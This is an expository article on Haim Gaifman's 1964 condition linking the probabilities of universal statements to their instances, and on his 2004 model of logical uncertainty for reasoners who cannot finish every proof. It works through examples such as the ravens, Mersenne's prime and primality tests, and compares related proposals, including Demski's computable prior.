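# The Gaifman condition and Gaifman's model of logical uncertainty

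## What does Gaifman's 1964 condition say about "for all" statements?

The Gaifman condition is a rule that ties the probability of a "for all" statement, such as "all ravens are black", to the probabilities of statements about particular ravens. The logician Haim Gaifman introduced it in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), as part of a general theory of probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. In 2004 he proposed something quite different, a model of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, such as whether a given large number is prime. In the 2010s, researchers working on the foundations of AI drew on both proposals in work that led to a theory called logical induction.

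The programme of attaching probabilities to formal sentences goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who worked with a small language that had names and a few predicates like "is black", but no way to write "all" or "some". Gaifman's early papers extended the programme to a full language with quantifiers, as Gaifman and Snir recount in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982).

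### Sentences, models and coherent assignments

A sentence of such a language is a formula with no free variables, so it is true or false once its symbols have a meaning. A formula φ(x) has a free variable x, and replacing x with a name produces an instance of the formula. In arithmetic, the names are the numerals 0, S0, SS0 and so on, where S means "the next number". Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers.

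Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, R(n)", where a computer can check R for any given n, as in "every number is a sum of four squares". A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m with R(n,m)", as in "for every n there is a prime larger than n". One failed check refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking can never refute a Π2 sentence, because however many values of m have failed for a given n, a larger one might work.

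A coherent assignment gives every sentence of the language a probability and follows two rules. Each theorem of the chosen theory gets probability 1. If the theory rules out that φ and ψ are both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). So equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and a sentence never gets a higher probability than anything it implies. The rules assume a reasoner who has already finished every deduction. Gaifman gave up this assumption, called logical omniscience, in 2004.

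Coherence can be pictured more concretely using models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the theory's axioms are true. PA has many models besides the ordinary numbers. Qiaochu Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) attributes to Gaifman the central theorem that an assignment is coherent exactly when some probability measure over models produces it, with P(φ) the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. Being unsure about a sentence that PA leaves undecided then amounts to being unsure which model of PA is the real system of numbers.

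One direction of the theorem is easy, since weights on models obey the two rules. For the other direction, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, use the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model whenever every finite part of it has one. Each sentence corresponds to the set of models that make it true. If no model belongs to every set in a shrinking sequence of such sets, compactness implies that some set in the sequence is already empty, so the probabilities reach 0. A standard result of measure theory then gives exactly one measure that matches the probabilities of the sentences. This measure is countably additive, meaning that it adds up correctly over infinite lists of non-overlapping sets, although the rules for sentences mentioned only finite sums.

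### The condition and the extension theorem

For a language whose names are the numerals, Gaifman's condition is

P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim (m → ∞) P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(m)).

Taking negations turns it into an equivalent rule for "there exists":

P(there is an x with φ(x)) = lim (m → ∞) P(φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(m)).

"For all x, φ(x)" implies every finite conjunction of its instances, so a coherent assignment never gives it a higher probability than the limit of those conjunctions' probabilities as more instances are included. Gaifman's condition adds that its probability is no lower than that limit.

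The limit runs over longer and longer conjunctions. A limit over single instances would be a different and much worse rule. Take arithmetic with one extra predicate B, read B(n) as "raven n is black", and number the ravens from 1. Suppose that raven n fails to be black with probability 1/(n+1)², independently of the others. The first raven is black with probability 0.75, the ninth with probability 0.99, and the single-instance probabilities climb towards 1. The chance that the first m ravens are all black is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

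(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × … × m(m+2)/(m+1)² = (m+2) / (2(m+1)).

This probability falls from 3/4 towards 1/2, so under the condition "all ravens are black" has probability 1/2. Ravens far along the sequence each have only a tiny chance of not being black, but there are many of them, so these chances add up. The probabilities of single instances do not determine the probability of the universal statement. Suppose each raven is black with probability 1/2. The universal statement then has probability 1/2 if all ravens share one colour, but 0 if each raven's colour is a separate coin toss.

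Gaifman proved a theorem about probabilities that satisfy the condition. If probabilities are assigned only to quantifier-free sentences, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 8 is not", in any way that obeys the finite rules, then there is exactly one way to extend them to all sentences, with any number of quantifiers, that satisfies the condition.

Gaifman and Snir prove this for arithmetic with added predicates, where the arithmetical symbols keep their ordinary meaning. There is at most one extension because the quantifiers can be removed in stages. Once all the quantifiers of a sentence are moved to the front, the condition expresses its probability as a limit of probabilities of finite conjunctions or disjunctions, which are equivalent to sentences with fewer alternations between "all" and "some". Repeating this step eventually leaves no quantifiers. There is at least one extension, again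 by compactness. In this setting, a world is a complete list of which ravens are black, and the quantifier-free probabilities extend to a countably additive measure over such lists. The set of worlds with a non-black raven is the union of the set where raven 1 is non-black, the set where raven 2 is, and so on, so the measure covers it too, and countable additivity yields the condition. If function symbols are added, the probabilities that f(n) is 0, is 1, is 2 and so on must also sum to 1.

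The raven example shows how peeling works on a sentence with two quantifiers, "for every n there is a non-black raven after raven n", which means that infinitely many ravens are non-black. The chance that every raven after the nth is black is 1/2 divided by (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which is (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance of a non-black raven after the nth is 1/(n+2). Such a raven also comes after every earlier raven, so the conjunction of the first n cases has the same probability. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the condition gives the whole sentence probability 0. The probabilities for individual ravens and the condition together imply that, with probability 1, only finitely many ravens are non-black.

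Dana Scott and Peter Krauss (1966) named the condition in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*. They also extended the theory to infinitary logic, which allows a single sentence to join countably many others with "and" or "or". In this logic, the infinite statement "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is black and …" is a sentence with its own probability.

### Learning from instances

A universal statement implies its instances, so its probability after m confirmed instances is its prior probability divided by the prior probability that all m instances are true. For the ravens with shrinking failure rates, this equals (m+1)/(m+2). The probability that all ravens are black is 0.5/0.55, about 0.91, after 9 black ravens, and 0.5/0.505, about 0.99, after 99. It falls to 0 if a single white raven is observed.

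Other priors behave very differently:

| Prior for the ravens | First m all black | "All black" after 9 black ravens | "All black" after 99 | Raven 10 black, after 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven n fails with probability 1/(n+1)² | (m+2)/(2(m+1)) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Independent, each black with probability 1/2 | 1/2^m | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same unknown bias for all, every bias equally likely | 1/(m+1) | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

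Hutter and colleagues use the coin-toss prior as a warning, though it looks neutral. Under this prior, no observation changes the forecast for the next raven, and the existence of a non-black raven has probability 1 from the start. Dropping Gaifman's condition would not help, because coherence alone caps the probability of the universal statement at 1/2^m for every m, so its probability must be 0. In the last row, the forecasts for the next raven improve with experience, but the universal statement still has probability 0.

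Gaifman and Snir describe a zero prior as a dogmatic commitment that no evidence can alter. Hutter and colleagues turn this into an exact criterion: the probability of a universal statement tends to 1 as its instances are observed if and only if its prior is positive and equals the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of those instances. The Gaifman condition guarantees the equality, but the positive probability has to come from a non-dogmatic prior, one that gives positive probability to every hypothesis in a stated class.

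Gaifman and Snir also prove that if the facts about individual cases arrive one after another, the probability of every sentence, however complex, tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, in all worlds except a set of probability 0. They call this an "inner" answer because the prior itself decides which worlds have probability 0. For the coin-toss prior, the world in which every raven is black is among the exceptions, so an observer there could fail to learn that every raven is black without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the learning takes.

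### Coherence without the condition

A coherent assignment need not satisfy Gaifman's condition, and the consistency of PA is a standard counterexample. If we number all possible proofs, the consistency of PA is the Π1 sentence "for all n, n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". If PA is consistent, a finite check verifies each instance, and PA proves each one. Every coherent assignment therefore gives probability 1 to every instance and to every finite conjunction of them.

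PA cannot prove the universal statement, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so there are models of PA in which it is false. In these models, some object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction", but it is a non-standard number, larger than every number that a numeral names. A probability assignment that puts weight 0.7 on the ordinary numbers and 0.3 on one of these models is coherent. It gives each instance probability 1 and the consistency of PA probability 0.7. Checking more instances never changes the 0.7, because conditioning on something already certain has no effect.

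Gaifman's condition excludes this. Hutter and colleagues show that a coherent assignment satisfies it exactly when the underlying measure gives weight 0 to models in which some "there is" sentence is true although no named object makes it true. The consistency of PA then gets probability 1. So does every true sentence of pure arithmetic, by the same reasoning, which makes the assignment far from computable. The ravens example needed a predicate from outside arithmetic because the condition rules out a probability of 1/2 for any purely arithmetical statement.

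The exclusion limits how open-minded an assignment can be. "PA is inconsistent" does not contradict the axioms of PA, but the condition still forces its probability to 0. Hutter and colleagues accept this and require positive probability only for sentences that have a model with named witnesses. To meet both this requirement and Gaifman's condition, they list these sentences, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights sum to 1. They prove that the assignments meeting both requirements are exactly those that can confirm every universal hypothesis that has such a model. The loss seems small for someone who uses "number" to mean the ordinary numbers, because the excluded models are models of something else.

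### Named objects and countable additivity

So how reasonable the condition is depends on which objects the names cover. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give the natural case for it in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If the objects form a sequence, then saying that all swans are white is just saying that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. They also give a more modest argument for people who suspect that the world holds more objects than any list. Inductive logic, they argue, is meant to help with the things we come across, and those do form a sequence.

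The case for the condition is much weaker when some objects lack names. In a language with a single name, a, and the predicate "is black", the condition makes "everything is black" exactly as probable as "a is black". It therefore gives probability 0 to the possibility that a is black and something else is not, which is unreasonable for a prior.

The "there exists" form of the condition can fail for continuous quantities, even when every object has a name. It fails for an ordinary distribution such as a point chosen at random on a line, which has probability 0 of landing on any given finite list of places but certainly lands somewhere. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that the condition no longer matches standard measure theory for uncountable domains. Their framework avoids the problem by quantifying only over natural numbers and fractions, and by describing a real number through the fractions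 that lie above it.

Mercier and colleagues go beyond the natural case and state that the condition follows from the finite rules whenever every model contains the named objects and no others. This claim is too strong, because their proof uses a countably additive measure over those models from Gaifman and Snir, who derive it for probabilities that already satisfy the condition.

A lottery shows what can go wrong without the Gaifman condition. There is one ticket for each natural number and exactly one winner, and the language has a name for each ticket and the predicate "wins". Any sentence mentions only finitely many tickets, and it has the same truth value in every world where the winner is a ticket it does not mention. Let its probability be 1 if it is true in those worlds and 0 if it is false. These probabilities obey all the finite rules, and every object has a name. But "some ticket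 wins" has probability 1, while "one of the tickets 0 to m wins" has probability 0 for every m.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that a lottery of this kind, fair between infinitely many tickets, was a legitimate state of belief, so he rejected countable additivity as a general law of probability. His followers will reject Gaifman's condition for the same reason. Their position gives sentences the same probabilities as a belief in unnamed objects would. The lottery assignment also arises from a countably additive measure over a wider class of models, if the measure puts all its weight on a model where the winner is an extra ticket with no name.

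Hutter and colleagues respond to unnamed critics who, they say, object that countable additivity lacks a good philosophical justification, or that finite beings can do without it because all experience is finite. They argue on practical grounds that it is usually easier to get results about the limit first and sharpen them afterwards, and that countable additivity can guide the search for priors that work well on finite evidence. This does not answer the first objection and only partly answers the second.

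The coin-toss ravens do support it, because a person who cares only about the next raven might well choose that prior, and asking what the prior implies for "all ravens are black" reveals its fault. But giving the universal statement a positive probability is enough to fix predictions about the next raven. Coherence then keeps the probabilities of the conjunctions from falling below that value, so they level off. The probability that the next raven is black, given that all the earlier ones were, is the ratio of one conjunction's probability to the previous one's, so it tends to 1. De Finetti's followers can keep this result and lose only the guarantee that the probability of the universal statement itself rises to 1. It may level off at a lower value, as the probability of PA's consistency did at 0.7.

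## How did Gaifman model a reasoner who cannot complete every proof?

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the prime numbers. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Checking this product needs only arithmetic that Mersenne already accepted. PA refutes "2^67 − 1 is prime", so every coherent assignment gives that sentence probability 0. Gaifman's 1964 framework therefore cannot represent Mersenne's belief, which was false but not unreasonable. Gaifman tried to fix this in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004).

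The fault comes from assuming logical omniscience. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) address a challenge the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with probability theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not show it.

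Gaifman starts from the view that the time and effort of computing should be treated like the time and effort of empirical inquiry. Suppose a person has a large heap of stones and wonders whether they would fill a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. The person could push the stones around, or count them and look for a factor on paper. Both methods take time and settle the same question. Nobody thinks it irrational to be unsure before moving the stones, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational to be unsure before doing the division. The division only brings out what the count already implied, but it still takes work, and that work matters to someone deciding whether to bet now or keep calculating.

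### Proofs that stay inside a set

In Gaifman's model, the agent has a finite set of sentences available. Some are axioms, and others are possible conclusions or intermediate steps. A proof counts only if every line is in the set. Sentence A locally implies sentence B if some derivation of B from A uses only sentences in the set.

A local probability gives each sentence in the set a number from 0 to 1. It obeys the familiar laws, but only as far as local proofs enforce them:

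- A sentence with a local proof gets probability 1.
- If A locally implies B, then A is no more probable than B.
- If the set contains both A and "not A", their probabilities sum to 1.
- If a local proof shows that A and B exclude each other, and "A or B" is in the set, its probability is P(A) + P(B).

Two sentences are equivalent for the agent if each locally implies the other, and the agent gives equivalent sentences the same probability. Grouping equivalent sentences gives what Gaifman calls a local algebra, whose elements are the possibilities the agent can tell apart. Sentences that PA proves equivalent may belong to different elements, because the proof can use a sentence outside the set.

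Gaifman restricts which sentences a proof may use rather than how long it may be, because implication by short proofs is not transitive. Suppose proofs are capped at ten lines, and it takes eight lines to get from A to B and another eight from B to C. Then A implies B and B implies C, but the proof from A to C may be too long. The agent's probabilities must still satisfy P(A) ≤ P(C), since this follows from P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C). Without transitivity, mutual implication is also not an equivalence relation, which the algebra requires. Restricting the set of sentences avoids these problems, because if both derivations stay inside the set, so does the one that joins them.

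In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) use the same chain of inequalities to raise a general problem. An agent that respects every obvious implication also respects every implication that follows by a chain of obvious steps, and such chains lead to many hard theorems. They conclude that no requirement on a single probability function can enforce all the obvious implications without enforcing others too. This result also applies to Gaifman's model. The model breaks the chains by leaving sentences out of the set, so an agent may miss an obvious step because its conclusion was left out.

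The instances of "for all" sentences are the natural ones to leave out. PA defines multiplication by general rules, one of which is that x times the successor of y equals x times y, plus x. An agent can give this rule probability 1, but to multiply Cole's two factors it has to apply the rule to particular large numbers. If those instances are missing from the set, the agent can't derive the product from the general rule. It then accepts the axioms of arithmetic and still has some confidence that 2^67 − 1 is prime. This works only if the set blocks every refutation. Leaving out Cole's multiplication alone would not be enough, because Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that the number is composite without finding a factor.

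The 1964 condition, which is a limit over infinitely many instances, has no grip on a finite set.

In a second version of the model, any sentence built from available sentences with the Boolean connectives "and", "or" and "not" is also available. This makes infinitely many sentences available, but k basic sentences can be true or false together in at most 2^k ways, so the local algebra stays finite. It is now a full Boolean algebra, so ordinary probability theory applies to all of it. But the agent has to be certain of every tautology built from its basic sentences.

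### When the set grows

An agent that works longer gets access to more sentences, and some that it doubted become provable. Gaifman's rule is to conditionalise on what has become provable, just as one would on an observation. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities to combinations of A and B:

| | B true | B false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A false | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both sentences have probability 0.5. The agent then finds a proof that A implies B. This rules out the case in which A is true and B false, and the remaining 0.8 has to be scaled up to 1. B rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and A falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A proof about how two sentences are related has changed the agent's opinion of each, although neither has been proved or refuted. (Researchers who took up conditionalisation on proofs in the 2010s ran into trouble with it.)

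### Is 2^400 − 593 prime?

Gaifman's main example comes from the randomised tests that computers use to look for large primes. To test a number n, the computer picks a random number below n and does a quick calculation with it that may show n is composite. The test never identifies a prime as composite, and it misses any composite number with probability at most 1/4. So if n is composite, the chance that ten independent tests all miss it is at most 4^−10, less than one in a million.

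Gaifman corrects the common error of concluding that a number n with ten negative tests is prime with probability at least 1 − 4^−10. The figure 4^−10 is the probability of the test results given that n is composite. Using Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that n is composite given the results also requires a prior.

Let the prior probability that n is prime be at least 1/1000. Then the posterior is at least

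(1/1000) / (1/1000 + (999/1000) × 4^−10) = 1 / (1 + 999/1,048,576) ≈ 0.99905,

which is just above 1 − 2^−10. That is still strong support, but the remaining doubt is about a thousand times larger than the common reading suggests. With a prior of one in a billion, the same ten tests would leave n with a probability of only about 0.001 of being prime.

Ordinary probability theory is enough if we know only that n was drawn at random from the numbers near 2^400. About one number in 277 is prime in that region, so 1/1000 is a cautious prior. The difficulty comes when we learn that n is 2^400 − 593. PA settles whether this number is prime, so a coherent assignment must then give its primality probability 0 or 1, and the ten tests become irrelevant.

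In the local model, if the agent's set contains neither a proof nor a refutation, the probability for the unnamed number can carry over to the named one. It should carry over only if the agent can learn nothing else relevant from the name, and here the agent can learn a little. The number 2^400 − 593 is plainly odd, and a quick check shows that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. About one in 74 numbers near 2^400 that pass these three checks is prime, so the prior goes up, and Gaifman's bound still holds.

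The justification for the carry-over is a judgement that the number is typical of its neighbours as far as the agent can tell. The laws of local probability don't supply that judgement, since they permit a prior of 10^−9 as well as one of 1/277.

### Hacking's and Garber's earlier proposals

Before Gaifman, Ian Hacking had tried to loosen logical omniscience in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a given person knows. Someone who knows A and knows that A implies B may not have drawn the conclusion, and for that person "not B" is still possible. Gaifman's agent has less freedom, because once the set is fixed, the agent must respect every proof inside it, even those it hasn't noticed. Hacking's approach describes real people more closely, but Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what is left of the distinction between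 coherent and incoherent opinions if each person decides what counts as possible. Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) later used Hacking's proposal as the basis for norms for changing one's opinions.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* (1983), kept the coherence requirement but changed the language it applies to. Many Bayesians had pictured a scientific robot with one ideal language for all of science, which Garber calls "global Bayesianism". His "local Bayesianism" is more like a pocket calculator. The user enters only the hypotheses and evidence that matter to the problem, and treats each as an atomic sentence, without internal structure. "h entails e" can be entered as another atomic sentence. Coherence then requires certainty about truth-functional tautologies but allows "h entails e" to have any probability.

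To make that sentence behave like an implication, Garber adds a condition called (K*):

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Under (K*), whenever A is true and A entails B, B is also true, except in cases of probability 0. Garber proves that some probability assignment satisfies (K*) while giving every sentence of the form "A entails B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

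Garber wanted this to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and this discovery raised his confidence in the theory. But if the evidence e already has probability 1, observing it cannot raise the probability of the theory h. Einstein learned that h entails e. Suppose h has probability 0.2, "h entails e" has probability 0.3, and both are true with probability 0.12. Learning the entailment then doubles the probability of h to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. Neither coherence nor (K*) requires this rise, since both also allow a joint probability of 0.06, which would leave h at 0.2.

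In this case, Gaifman's rule for a growing set can't capture the discovery of a proof of e from h if the set contains only h, e and their combinations. If e is certain, then the plain conditional "if h then e" is certain too, at least in the version of the model with all Boolean combinations. Conditionalising on it therefore changes nothing, however surprising the proof. The agent would need a separate sentence saying that a proof of e from h exists. Arithmetic can code such sentences, so Gaifman's set can include one.

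Gaifman's model requires more than Garber's in other respects. Garber's calculation ignores all structure below the level of whole sentences, so "2^67 − 1 is prime" has no connection to Cole's multiplication unless someone adds one by hand. In Gaifman's model, the connection follows automatically once the set contains the instances needed for the multiplication.

### What the agent is still assumed to know

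Gaifman concedes that his agent finds every proof inside the set. How much of an idealisation this is depends on the version. In the first version, the search is easy for a computer. It starts with the axioms in the set, adds every sentence in the set that follows in one step, and repeats until nothing new appears. For a set of a thousand sentences, this takes at most a thousand rounds.

The second version requires much more, because a truth table for only 30 basic sentences has over a billion rows. Some hard arithmetic can also be written as tautologies. For example, 2^61 − 1 is prime, though Mersenne left it off his list. One can write the binary digits of two unknown factors as basic sentences and spell out long multiplication using "and", "or" and "not". The claim that no two factors greater than 1 give 2^61 − 1 then becomes a very long tautology, so an agent certain of all tautologies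 is certain of it. Garber's calculator has the same problem if someone enters the digits. Seidenfeld and colleagues object to both Garber and Gaifman that a person's limited reasoning need not match any neat closure rule, and this example supports their objection.

People also fail to combine things they know. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who knows how each piece may move but still overlooks a checkmate. According to Schwarz, the central problem is how agents store and retrieve information, which discussions of logical omniscience often ignore. Gaifman's model can represent the chess player only by leaving some of the relevant sentences out of the set. That gets the probabilities right, but it treats a failure to connect thoughts as a lack of access to them.

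Gaifman also leaves open which sentences belong in the set. He holds that all perspectives are local, so there is no complete set that would be the correct choice. A modern reader who sees Mersenne's mistake is using a larger set that includes a refutation, and that set is incomplete too. This fits the way opinions shift with context, but it makes the model hard to test, because one can reproduce almost any pattern of mathematical ignorance by choosing the set after the fact.

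### Other ways to model the same reasoner

Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that none of these proposals comes with a theory of decision. An agent can bet with local probabilities, but it has no guidance on whether to bet now or enlarge the set first, which was the point of Savage's example.

Elga and Rayo offer such advice, but they give up the single probability function. They describe two crossword solvers who both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Asked for a word ending in MT, one fills it in and the other can't think of it. Their theory gives each agent a table of coherent probability functions, and the circumstances of a choice determine which function guides it. The second solver has one function for when "dreamt" has come to mind and another for when it hasn't. As the agent's attention shifts, new batches of obvious information become available, and the agent chooses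 what to attend to next by maximising expected utility. The table resembles a family of Gaifman's local perspectives with an added rule for moving between them.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane instead let the agent be incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. In the betting game that de Finetti used to define coherence, a bookie posts prices and is incoherent if a gambler can choose bets that win whatever happens. Their rate of incoherence is the gambler's guaranteed gain divided by a measure of the amounts at stake. For one price p on a quantity whose true value is the constant c, one version of the rate is |c − p|. If Mersenne had posted a price of 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 if 2^67 − 1 is prime, his rate would have been 0.7, because the number is composite and the bet is worth 0.

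They also prove that an incoherent agent can learn with Bayes' rule. A random point in a circle lands in the inscribed square with probability 2/π. An agent who is unsure of this mathematical constant can draw points, count how many land in the square, and update. Under mild conditions, the agent's opinion approaches 2/π and the rate of incoherence goes to 0. This is a very slow way to find digits of π, and in a related example they use 10^16 points to establish the sixth decimal. But the result shows that an agent can learn sensibly about mathematics without being coherent, and the agent never has to specify a set of available sentences.

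MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, evaluates methods that assign a number between 0 and 1 to every question in a class, such as "is n prime?" for all n in some range. MacFie uses a class rather than a single question because the best answer to a single question is always its truth value, which a program could have stored. A scoring rule penalises the distance from the truth, and the best method is the one with the lowest average penalty among those that a computer can run within a fixed limit.

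Suppose an agent gives each number from 1 to 100 a probability of being prime, and the penalty is the squared error. Since 25 of the numbers are prime, answering 0.5 every time gives an average penalty of 0.25, and answering 0.25 every time gives 0.1875. With a little computing, the agent can separate even numbers from odd ones, and answering 0 for the even numbers and 0.48 for the odd ones lowers the average penalty to about 0.135. All three methods satisfy Gaifman's laws as long as the agent's set contains no proofs that settle whether the numbers are prime, and the laws don't rank the methods.

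However, MacFie's approach has a narrower scope. It covers only questions that an algorithm can decide, since a bet on a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted would never pay out. The result also depends on which class one puts a question in and what limit one sets on computation. MacFie mostly sets the limit at polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. Since 2002 mathematicians have known a polynomial-time algorithm that decides primality without error, so under that limit the best method gives every prime a probability of 1 and every other number 0. Gaifman's example would then involve no uncertainty unless one set a tighter limit, such as the time needed for ten random tests.

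## Can a computable procedure satisfy the 1964 condition?

Gaifman's 1964 condition is much harder to mechanise than the reasoning of his 2004 agent. In pure arithmetic, the condition rules out all uncertainty.

### The collapse to truth

PA proves every true numerical statement, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and refutes every false one, so a coherent assignment over PA gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. If the assignment also satisfies the condition, the probabilities of the quantified sentences are then determined in stages.

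A true Π1 sentence gets probability 1, as the consistency of PA did, because PA proves each of its instances. If a Π1 sentence is false, PA refutes some instance, so the sentence gets 0. The negations of these sentences are the simplest "there is" sentences, so their probabilities are also fixed at 0 or 1. The Π2 sentence "for every n there is a prime larger than n" has instances like "there is a prime larger than 50", which therefore already have probability 0 or 1. If all the instances have probability 1, so do their finite conjunctions, and the limit is 1. If one instance has probability 0, so does the whole sentence. Further quantifiers work the same way. Mercier and colleagues use this induction to prove that the only remaining assignment gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

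Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth then implies that no program can compute the assignment. By the theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences, because such a formula could be used to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. Arithmetic can describe any computation, so if a program computed the assignment, "has probability above 1/2" would translate into a formula that picks out the true sentences.

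The same argument excludes limit-computable assignments, which a program approaches through a sequence of guesses, without any computable bound on how long the guesses take to settle. The limit of such a sequence is also definable in arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies.

### The price of an open mind about ravens

Uncertainty remains only if the language has vocabulary from outside arithmetic, such as the predicate "raven n is black". Gaifman and Snir studied such languages. Their priors assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, so no formula defines them on the whole language. Gaifman and Snir therefore measure a prior's complexity by its values on quantifier-free sentences about ravens, which determine all its other values. By this measure, the three raven priors compared earlier are all computable.

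Mercier and colleagues object that this definition covers only sentences without any real arithmetic, although the point of using a rich language was to include arithmetic. Their complaint about the word "definable" is fair, but Gaifman and Snir also show that calculating the probabilities of the other sentences takes at most one further limit for each alternation of quantifiers. For the ravens with shrinking failure rates, a program can print the probability that the first m ravens are all black for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each number is an upper bound on the probability that all ravens are black, but a reader can never tell from the printout alone that the numbers approach 0.5 and not something lower.

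Gaifman and Snir then ask how non-dogmatic a computable prior can be. They adapt an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an adversary reads the prior and always gives the next raven the colour with the lower probability. Suppose that, under the prior, every raven has the same unknown chance of being black, and all values of that chance are equally likely. Black and non-black are equally probable for the first raven, so the adversary can choose either. If it chooses black, the probability that the second raven is black rises to 2/3, so the adversary makes the second raven non-black. The two colours are then equally probable again, and the adversary makes the third raven black.

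The result is a strict alternation, which a person would spot within a dozen ravens. But under the prior, the next raven never has more than an even chance of continuing the pattern, no matter how long it has lasted. The first ten ravens follow the pattern with probability 1/2772, and all ravens do so with probability 0.

Gaifman and Snir prove that every computable prior has a blind spot like this. For any small margin, there is a computable pattern whose next step never gets a conditional probability above 1/2 plus the margin. The margin is there because a program may never finish checking whether a number is exactly 1/2. We can repair the prior by averaging it with one that gives the missed pattern high probability. The average is still computable and strictly less dogmatic, but it has a blind spot of its own, so no computable prior is the least dogmatic.

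A limit-computable prior can do better. When the added vocabulary consists only of predicates, Gaifman and Snir's construction gives positive probability to every consistent Π1 hypothesis about the ravens, including every computable pattern. The hard part is determining which hypotheses are consistent. The procedure can treat each one as consistent until it finds a finite contradiction, so it revises its classification of each at most once.

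This continues up the arithmetical hierarchy, in which computable functions form one level, limit-computable functions the next, and limits of limit-computable functions the one after that. For each level, there is a prior one level higher that gives a sentence probability 0 only if every prior on the lower level does too. Gaifman and Snir build it by listing all the lower-level priors, which requires the higher level, and giving them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

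Moving to higher levels of the hierarchy does not remove all dogmatism, though. Consider the hypothesis that raven n is black exactly when n is the code number of a true sentence of arithmetic. A Π2 sentence can express this, because it can state how the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of simpler ones. Suppose a prior gives this hypothesis a positive probability p. Then the probability that the hypothesis holds and raven n is black is p if n codes a true sentence and 0 otherwise. A definable prior of this kind would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So every definable prior, at every level, gives this consistent hypothesis probability 0.

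### Coherent procedures that converge

Even without the condition, no program can compute probabilities that are coherent over PA. Mercier and colleagues show that such a program could be used to build a complete theory. We would go through all sentences in turn and add either the sentence or its negation, choosing the first one the program finds that keeps the probability of the conjunction of everything added so far above 0. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

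Limit-computable coherent assignments exist. Mercier and colleagues describe a simple construction that goes through the sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA and the earlier choices refute it. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, so the procedure accepts sentences provisionally and revises its choices when it finds a refutation. The choice for each sentence eventually stops changing. The accepted sentences form a theory that gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, but a mixture of several such theories gives values in between. If one theory starts from "raven 3 is black" and another from its negation, weighting them equally gives that sentence probability 1/2.

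They find this of little use to finite reasoners, because no stage of the computation shows how close the guess is to its limit. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve. If the guesses could only rise, each would at least be a lower bound on the limit. Coherence rules this out too, because P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ). Rising guesses for "not φ" would give falling upper bounds on P(φ), and the upper and lower bounds would converge, making P(φ) computable.

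Abram Demski proposed a more open-minded limit-computable prior in 2012. It starts with the axioms of PA and draws sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely. Each sentence joins the theory only if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. Each run almost surely produces a complete and consistent theory, so the probabilities are coherent. A program can approach these probabilities by searching longer and longer proofs for contradictions. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses a variant that draws random programs instead of sentences. Since a program can print an endless list of sentences, a single draw can add infinitely many axioms.

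Demski's prior gives every sentence consistent with PA a positive probability, because that sentence might be the first one drawn. This is why it violates Gaifman's condition. If "PA is inconsistent" has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn first, the probability that PA is consistent is at most 0.999999, but the condition requires it to be 1.

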